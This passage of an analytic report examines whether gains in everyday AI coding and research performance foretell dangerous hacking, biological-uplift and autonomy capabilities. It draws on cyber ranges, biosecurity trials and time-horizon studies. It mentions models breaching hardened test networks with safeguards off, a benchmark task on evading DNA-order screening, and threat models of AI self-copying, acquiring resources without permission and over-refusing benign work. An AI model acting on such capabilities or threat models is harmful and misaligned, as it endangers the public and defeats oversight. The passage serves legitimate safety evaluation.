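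Possible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people add to the doubt. Peters found much shorter time horizons for hacking (six minutes for the best models of mid-2025) than METR found for software, and acknowledged that inaccurate estimates of human time could explain much of the difference.

A fixed token limit makes models comparable, but it understates the newest models' abilities the most. AISI found that newer models keep improving as their token budgets grow, while older ones level off sooner. It also found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only with a larger budget. If users of a coding assistant mostly ask for short jobs, its success rate measures what the model can do with few tokens, and an attacker may be willing to use many more.

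By spring 2026, AISI's narrow suite was also becoming too easy to measure the best models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time and the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but the suite's longest task takes 12 hours, which is too short to measure how far above. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

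### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI then combined public results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one score, using a modified version of the method it uses for its field-specific indexes. It fitted a straight line to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

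These figures apply to the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Some of the first comparisons used an earlier internal checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5, which led people to conclude that Anthropic's model and GPT-5.5 were equally good at hacking. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated and couldn't show a gap. Comparing the ordinary coding scores of the April version and the earlier checkpoint would be an unusually direct test of whether gains in coding predict gains in hacking, since both are versions of one model.

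The index mostly measures exploit development. It also includes a test of turning plain instructions into shell commands, which is ordinary work for system administrators, so even this index does not sharply separate benign tests from hazardous ones. There is good evidence of a large jump in exploit development. Anthropic found that earlier models could rarely build an exploit that let them run any code they chose on the target, and that Mythos Preview often could, even with very little information about the flaw. Mythos Preview also exploited every case Anthropic tried from a collection of 405 financial programs that real attackers had robbed. In CyScenarioBench, which GPT-5.2-Codex had failed completely, Mythos Preview finished 29.2% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 16.6%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark finished none.

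Epoch AI is less sure about discovery. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. The rise coincides with the release, but Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws. May's figure was 3.6 times the 2025 average, and 3.6 times as much searching with an older model might have produced the same result.

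Earlier models were already good at this work. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The strongest evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four false reports. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Curl was a hard test, though, because its maintainers had already used other tools to remove the easy flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, however, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers.

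Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in making fewer false reports and better judging which flaws matter. Both help a defender who has to read the reports, and both depend partly on exploit development, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. The model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them therefore improved by different amounts. A company that had predicted "hacking ability" from coding success would have been wrong about at least one of them.

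### By-product or deliberate training?

Anthropic stated that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview in these hacking skills. If so, they came with general progress, and other developers should expect the same as their models improve, whether or not they want it. The company with the coding assistant could then produce a capable attacker by accident, even though it trains the assistant only on customers' programming.

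Beren Millidge, a researcher who works on training language models, thinks instead that Anthropic probably trained the model directly on attack and defence, using reinforcement learning. Millidge has no inside information and calls this idea "highly speculative". Hacking suits reinforcement learning very well because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than carrying it out, so a program can assign the rewards. There is also an almost endless supply of free software to practise on. Anthropic already had isolated environments, built for training coding agents, and hacking tests from its own safety audits that it could turn into exercises.

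Millidge also notes that the model's gains were huge in hacking, substantial on SWE-bench (the collection of real bug fixes), and smaller in most other areas. Making a model larger usually improves all its skills a little, while a sharp rise in one skill usually comes from training on that skill.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because if hacking grew out of coding, we would also expect both to rise while other subjects lagged. The argument then rests on hacking having risen *more* than coding, which is hard to establish with different tests. A benchmark on which older models scored near zero leaves far more room for a large gain than one on which they already solved most of the tasks.

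Coding matters even in Millidge's account, because it gets the training started. Reinforcement learning can reward a model only for attacks that sometimes succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that succeeds at a hacking task once in 10,000 tries has a 0.6% chance of earning any reward in 64 attempts. If better programming raises its success rate to one in 50, the chance is 73%, and training can then build on those successes. A rise in coding success would therefore suggest that a model could quickly *learn* to hack. Whether it had learned would depend on what the developer chose to train, which can't be determined from customers' success rates.

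Some later results from OpenAI help separate the two explanations. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a flaw already described to it. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI specialised for security work, scored 32.1%. The general-purpose GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports a score of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built from Astra and trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws.

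One generation of general progress therefore raised the score more than specialising the previous generation's model did, and specialising the newer model added only about six points. That gain is larger than it looks, since ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow a full exploit. The results favour the view that hacking ability comes largely with general progress, but they don't settle the matter, because a "general-purpose" model may have practised plenty of hacking in training and the three scores may come from slightly different set-ups.

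GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, supports the same conclusion. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. Either general progress was making models better at hacking at two companies, or both companies had started to train them for it. I lean towards a mixture, in which hacking ability came mainly from coding skill but also from at least some practice on security problems, since ordinary software work includes finding and fixing security bugs.

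### The Zero Energy test

AISI's cyber ranges come closer to a real attack than single tasks do. In "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps across a small, undefended company network that it has already entered. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, estimates that this would take a human expert about twenty hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Its later checkpoint finished that range in six of ten attempts and the second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. By July, the leading American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones.

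A model's rank on narrow tasks doesn't always hold on a full cyber range. Most requests to a coding assistant are more like the narrow tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), matched leading models from four months earlier on its narrow tasks. The Decoder reports that on The Last Ones, a full range, open models trailed the leading ones by about seven months. It adds that such tests can't show whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

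AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in the earlier ranges, didn't plant a route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

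| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on this range, which puts its true success rate there at 78% or higher, with 95% confidence. AISI saw both Astra models do original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before.

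Several things made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists others: nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. A configuration error also gave them more initial access than AISI intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they had no passwords but in effect started with a foothold in the network.

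These conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies. They explain less of the difference between the models, since Sol apparently had the same advantages and still failed. However, Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different instructions, and AISI regards the results for all three models as "a floor, not a ceiling".

The jump from no successes to all successes also exaggerates the change in ability. Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, and a multi-step attack fails if any essential step fails, so a moderate improvement can turn consistent failure into consistent success. Irregular's comparison of Sol and Astra gives a better idea of the size of the change because it used graded tests.

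| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |

Success roughly doubled on most of the harder tests and more than quadrupled on the easy real systems. Neither model succeeded at Irregular's top level of difficulty, and Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so the two testers evidently use different standards for that term.

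### What someone watching coding scores would have seen

An ordinary coding benchmark that still has room for higher scores can give better warning of gains in hacking than a hacking benchmark that models have already maxed out. Mythos Preview scored substantially higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench, and that gain alone would have been good reason to repeat the hacking tests. Both models scored 100% on the tasks Anthropic runs from Cybench, a well-known hacking benchmark, so those scores could not show any difference between them.

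The coding scores would not have shown how large the jump in hacking was. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's software results, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4.0. One new model can't move a trend line very far, so the small change doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was close to the line. But if the line rested on ten models spread evenly from September 2024 to February 2026, Mythos Preview would need to be only about two months ahead of the trend in April to produce that change. On Epoch's hacking index, it was seven months ahead. The two scales differ and the number of models is a guess, but the calculation suggests that the model's lead in coding was perhaps a third of its lead in hacking.

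For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the answer depends on which ordinary scores someone followed. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Anyone following general ability would have known that Astra was a major advance and that old test results no longer applied.

The coding results alone were less clear. OpenAI called Astra the best model available for software engineering, but noze notes that it came third on an index of coding agents, and on Epoch's software engineering scale it was three points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. These rankings compare Astra with its rivals and don't show how much better it was than Sol. Someone who used them to decide which model most needed a hacking test would have started with a competitor's. That might not have been a mistake, since AISI has not yet tested other developers'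 models on Zero Energy.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are a clearer example. Both models averaged 65% on Epoch's tests of its own staff's work, though Epoch had changed some of the tasks over time, so the match may be partly luck. On Zero Energy, the newer model needed about a third of the time and 40% of the money that the older one did. Faster servers or lower prices could account for some of that saving, but a cheaper attack is more dangerous whatever the reason. The success rates on office work gave no sign of the saving.

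Direct tests of hacking ability did give a warning. OpenAI had rated Sol only High, but after preliminary tests of Astra it announced, before the model's release, that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Yet AISI, which had tested hacking ability throughout the year and repeatedly raised its forecasts, was still surprised. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

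## Do gains in research work foretell biological danger?

A hacking agent can carry out a whole attack from a computer, but making a dangerous virus also takes physical work. Somebody has to get materials, keep cells alive and notice when an experiment is going wrong. A model could therefore become much more useful to scientists without making a would-be attacker much more dangerous.

Suppose the company with the coding assistant starts selling it to biologists, who use it to read papers, plan experiments, analyse results and program laboratory machines. If it gets better at this work, the gain may come from any of several abilities, which need not improve together. The assistant may simply recall more textbook biology. It may be better at troubleshooting failed experiments, or at design work on a computer, such as planning how pieces of DNA will fit together. Or its advice may make people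 more successful at the bench, where they handle the cells and liquids themselves.

Researchers call the help that people get from AI *uplift*. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure it as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

The people without AI can still use search engines and textbooks, so $U$ measures only what AI adds to those. A value of 1 means AI adds nothing.

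### Scores above the experts'

Ren and colleagues found that general ability predicts textbook knowledge well, even of hazardous biology. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder because it asks about practical problems in virology laboratories and requires a model to pick out every true statement from a list. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the leading model in the test's first results scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. *Bio hazards*, a 2026 article, reports that the latest models score 55% to 61% on what appears to be the same test, about as good as teams of top virologists.

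In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on design work done on a computer. The models had software tools and three tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, programming a robot that handles liquids, and disguising a DNA order so that it gets past suppliers' checks for dangerous sequences. Biologists with programming experience had up to five hours for each task.

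| Task | Experts' average | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 33% | 70–100% |
| Programming the robot | 20% | 51–100% |
| Getting past suppliers' checks | 22% | 39–78% |

Scores include partial credit and leave out attempts that a model refused. The last row covers only four models because the other four refused that task on all or nearly all attempts. That task was also the hardest for the models that did answer, probably because no published method for it exists.

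The experts may have been at a disadvantage because they had to do everything in code, whereas biologists normally use a dedicated design program. Some of the experts' errors were programming errors.

Liu and colleagues say that the benchmark's main limitation is that an agent can do most of the work by writing code. An assistant that improves only at programming should therefore also get better at this part of biology, as long as its model already knows the biology or can look it up. Such code has also worked outside a simulator. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, now an old model, wrote scripts for a real laboratory robot and corrected them when a person showed it the error messages. The robot assembled the intended DNA in all three attempts.

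It is less clear how closely ABC-Bench scores follow general ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer and more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, scored higher on the robot task (100% to 51%) but lower on fragment design (70% to 96%). Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4 on fragment design (100% to 71%) and about the same on the robot task (90% to 93%). The fragment-design comparisons are hard to interpret because three of the four models refused at least half of the samples, and the remaining samples may have been unusually easy or hard. Two of the three tasks are also nearly saturated.

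Models are much weaker at deciding what experiment to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records that existed just before each of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, then scored their choices against what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 18.4%. The agents usually interpreted the earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't.

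### Novices on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helps people with little or no experience of complex biology. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, typically did one task each, either with or without AI.

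AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio.

| Who took the VCT | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% |
| Virologists with the internet | 22% |
| Novices with AI, 2025 | 28% |
| Leading model alone, 2025 | 44% |
| Latest models alone, 2026 | 55–61% |

Novices with AI did better than virologists without it. But they did worse than the best model would have done alone, as was usual in the study. Some novices distrusted good answers, and others may not have known how to ask for them.

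AI gave no advantage on one long virology problem, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everybody the scientific paper on which the problem was based. They suspect that this removed the need to search for information, which is where AI would have helped. (They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is less reliable than the others.)

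### Novices at the bench

These studies did not test hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot, had people with no laboratory experience attempt a common but complex procedure. The largest trial so far is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit Active Site.

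From June to August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received a protocol or instruction in using the equipment. Participants had five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

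| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Kept cells growing | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Only four people with AI and five without completed the core tasks, so the first row is weak evidence. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the study would have had only about a 36% chance of producing a significant result even if AI truly doubled the odds of success.

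AI looks more helpful when partial progress is counted. The group with AI had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind. Hong and colleagues chose to run this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

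The trial is still fairly strong evidence against a very large effect. Both intervals in the table end at 2.62, so the mid-2025 models are unlikely to have given novices close to a fivefold uplift under these conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double.

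The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more worried. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covered in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, found that AI makes a non-expert almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. AISI's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. These findings are compatible with the trial, because writing a protocol is work on a computer, where Zhang and colleagues also found a large uplift, and some of Active Site's novices succeeded at hard tasks without any AI.

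### Why test scores run ahead of real help

Experts write biology benchmarks, and their questions contain the right technical terms and all the relevant facts. A novice with a dish of dying cells may not know which facts matter or notice a wrong answer. Benchmark material is also tidier than in real life. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. OpenAI built a test of 100 routine tasks to cover that kind of evidence.

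Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) show in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that poor manual skills were only part of the problem, and that better models might have helped. They and their colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio went through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list before joining them together. They could make this choice entirely on a computer, and the models often gave them bad advice about it.

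The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their final attempt with both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. If all 56 had started correctly and done as well as those 29, about 23 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spot bad advice may also be more careful at the bench.

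Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Improvement in ordinary design work on a computer would therefore probably have been a warning of greater uplift in this task, and a repeat of the trial today could well find more uplift than the original did.

A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose a project succeeds only if a person gets the design right, with probability $p_d$, and then carries it out by hand, with probability $p_h$:

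$$P(\text{success}) = p_d \times p_h$$

If AI raises $p_d$ from 40% to 95% while $p_h$ stays at 10%, success rises from 4% to 9.5%. Scores on a test of design skill would rise sharply to near the maximum, while about nine in ten attempts still failed. If a laboratory robot, or a model that can watch through a camera and correct the user, then raises $p_h$ to 50%, success jumps to 47.5% but the design score doesn't change. High scores on design tests can therefore come well before real danger, and the later increase in danger may not show up in them.

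### Could a cheap test stand in for a trial?

Trials are slow. According to METR (2026), the Active Site trial occupied four people full-time for over a year and cost $1.9 million. METR puts the cost of the VCT at an estimated $0.4 million and that of another leading biology benchmark at $2.9 million, so a trial is not unusually expensive. But a developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model, whereas each trial needs a new group of novices. By the time Active Site published its results in February 2026, the models it had tested were no longer the newest.

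Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift from benchmark scores $B_1, \dots, B_n$:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Researchers would estimate the weights $\beta$ from older models that have been tested in both benchmarks and human trials. They could then predict the uplift from a new model within days, and run another trial only as a spot check or when the prediction was alarming. The company in our example wants to do something similar with its success rate.

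The weights are hard to estimate because there are hardly any trials. The Active Site trial doesn't isolate $U$ for any one model, since participants switched freely among models from three companies. Even with more trials, an uplift measured on harmless tasks might not carry over to harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance measure the average benefit to typical users, while safety depends on the greatest benefit to a determined attacker.

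They propose that a harmless stand-in should explain at least 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5, before anybody relies on it for dangerous ones. The hypothetical chain from everyday success to danger, with a correlation of about 0.51, would barely pass.

### Taking the knowledge out

So far, the models have had hazardous knowledge and general ability together. Developers can also separate the two on purpose.

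One method is *unlearning*, a short round of further training that disrupts a finished model's knowledge of a chosen subject. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who created the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge, applied it to a model with seven billion parameters. The model's score on the biology questions fell from about 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point, so unlearning had mainly lowered the part of the hazardous ability that is separate from general ability.

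Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed that training a model on just ten unrelated examples could bring back most of the dangerous knowledge that had been removed from it. A company that trains its assistant on users' work every day might restore such knowledge by accident, without any unusual rise in the assistant's success on everyday tasks.

Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works better than trying to remove the knowledge later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They found no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtered models resisted learning the missing material even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of it. But the models could still use the relevant information when a prompt contained it. An agent with a search tool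 can find such information itself, and a better general model will make better use of it, so filtering weakens the link between general ability and biological danger but doesn't eliminate it.

These were small models by current standards, and the tests mainly measured knowledge. Troubleshooting and programming skills would be harder to filter out because a model learns them from a lot of harmless material.

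### What biologists' everyday use would show

The company's records of its biologists' work would show that the assistant had written a plan, but usually not whether the experiment worked. The Active Site trial is a rare case in which researchers recorded both the conversations and the results. People who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells (the odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73), and neither were people who uploaded more images. Users were also less satisfied with the AI's help in the eighth week than in the second, even though as a group they were getting further than the people without AI.

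Professional scientists have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. So the use of AI for biology can grow quickly while laboratory work changes little.

The customers also differ from the people in the trials. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. If so, rising success among professional biologists would overstate what a novice could do, and the trials of novices would understate what a trained attacker could do.

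Safeguards block the requests most relevant to biological danger, so the overall success rate can hide gains on them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of the company's biology requests concern viruses. The assistant succeeds at half of those and 70% of the rest, or 66% overall. A new version can handle 80% of virus requests and does no better on the rest, but its safeguard blocks nine virus requests out of ten. Despite the 30-point gain in virology, recorded success falls to 57.6% if the company counts blocked requests as failures, and rises only to 70.2% if it leaves them out.

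Refusal rates can differ this much between models. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards of 2025. Several of the newer models that Liu and colleagues tested refused every sample of the task about suppliers' checks, although the researchers had worded it to hide its purpose. Safeguards can also block harmless work. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers requests of all kinds. In the company's tests, the Beam model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones.

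The company can still see how well the assistant does related harmless work. In ABC-Bench, for example, only one of the eight models refused any samples of the robot task. If the assistant suddenly got much better at programming laboratory robots, the company would have a good reason to test its biology skills with the safeguards off. But it could not tell from the robot programs how well the assistant would answer the questions it normally refuses.

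### Models that design biology

Some of the most worrying biological abilities belong to specialised models that do no office work. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences, much as a language model learns from text, and can propose new sequences. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which two such models, Evo and Evo 2, designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. No published study has yet turned an AI design into a working new virus that infects people. Doing so would require several further abilities.

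A coding assistant's success rate doesn't show how good these models are. Usage data from the models themselves is often missing too. In one survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the leading tools its researchers rated as potentially dangerous were fully open source. People can run such tools on their own computers, where no developer sees how they use them.

People can also retrain models. Evo 2's developers left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise virus variants that escape the immune system. Everyday use of the original model would not have revealed that it could gain this ability.

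General models also matter for specialised ones because an agent can operate a specialised model for somebody who doesn't know how. Chan and colleagues describe junior researchers carrying out successful gene-editing experiments with an agent system called CRISPR-GPT, and they report that Claude has designed working proteins on its own. If the company's assistant gets better at installing scientific software, running it and checking the output, many more people may be able to use specialised tools. The company could see that improvement in its telemetry, but it wouldn't see the added danger if the assistant stayed the same and somebody else released a more dangerous tool that the assistant could run.

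## Do gains on long unsupervised tasks foretell dangerous autonomy?

An AI system acting on its own could do most of its damage through a computer, without physical work in a laboratory. Testers worry most about three abilities. A system might copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control and keep itself running there. It might acquire money, accounts and computing power without permission. Or it might automate AI research, so that AI improves faster than people can test it or build safeguards.

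All three overlap with ordinary work much more than biology does. An agent that spends hours moving a company's database to a new server has to plan, keep track of what it has done, and notice and fix its mistakes. An agent copying itself to a rented server would have to do the same, using many of the same commands. The overlap can be complete for AI research, since the benign tasks that engineers at an AI company give a coding agent are often AI research.

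In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) classified the causes of 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in two. o1 gave up too early more often (16 times to GPT-4's 8), but its failures came from harder tasks.

An agent that recovers from more of its mistakes can complete much longer tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and any mistake ends the task, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If it learns to recover from half of its mistakes, that number doubles to 138. The gain applies to any long task with similar steps, whether benign or harmful.

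### The equation behind the time horizon

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of this kind of progress. For the original version, Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, from one-second questions to software projects that take many hours. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times as fast. These task lengths come from more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, except for 21 tasks whose lengths the researchers had to estimate.

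The curve they fitted has the same S-shape as the test-theory formula, with human time in place of difficulty:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks, $\beta$ averages about 0.6. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds at 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks, and 80% of tasks that take about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons in their data.

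The formula also applies to the invented coding assistant, whose success rate rose from 65% to 75% in three months. If all its tasks were equally long, the work didn't change and the whole gain was real, its time horizon would have grown by about 74%, or 0.8 of a doubling. If leading models double their horizons every four months, that is about three months of progress, so this modest-looking rise could mean that the assistant had kept pace with the best models.

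### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. By early 2025, o3 had reached 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days), and it has grown faster since.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative but did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16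 hours.

METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon reached the top of Cotra's range with more than a month of the year left.

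The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as two people's times usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

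Equal growth in the horizon doesn't always mean an equal gain in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company that tracks its assistant's horizon should take the second increase much more seriously.

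### Predicting one field from another

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software. METR's 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons in other fields from existing benchmark scores and Tesla's self-driving data.

| Field | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
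| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

The level of ability in one field was a poor guide to the level in another. An agent with a 100-minute horizon in coding had a horizon of only about two minutes in desktop computer use, a fifty-fold gap. The growth rate was a better guide. That gap is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling, and METR likewise puts computer use about two years behind. So a company could have roughly predicted how fast computer use would improve from how fast coding was improving, as long as it had measured computer use once to find the starting point.

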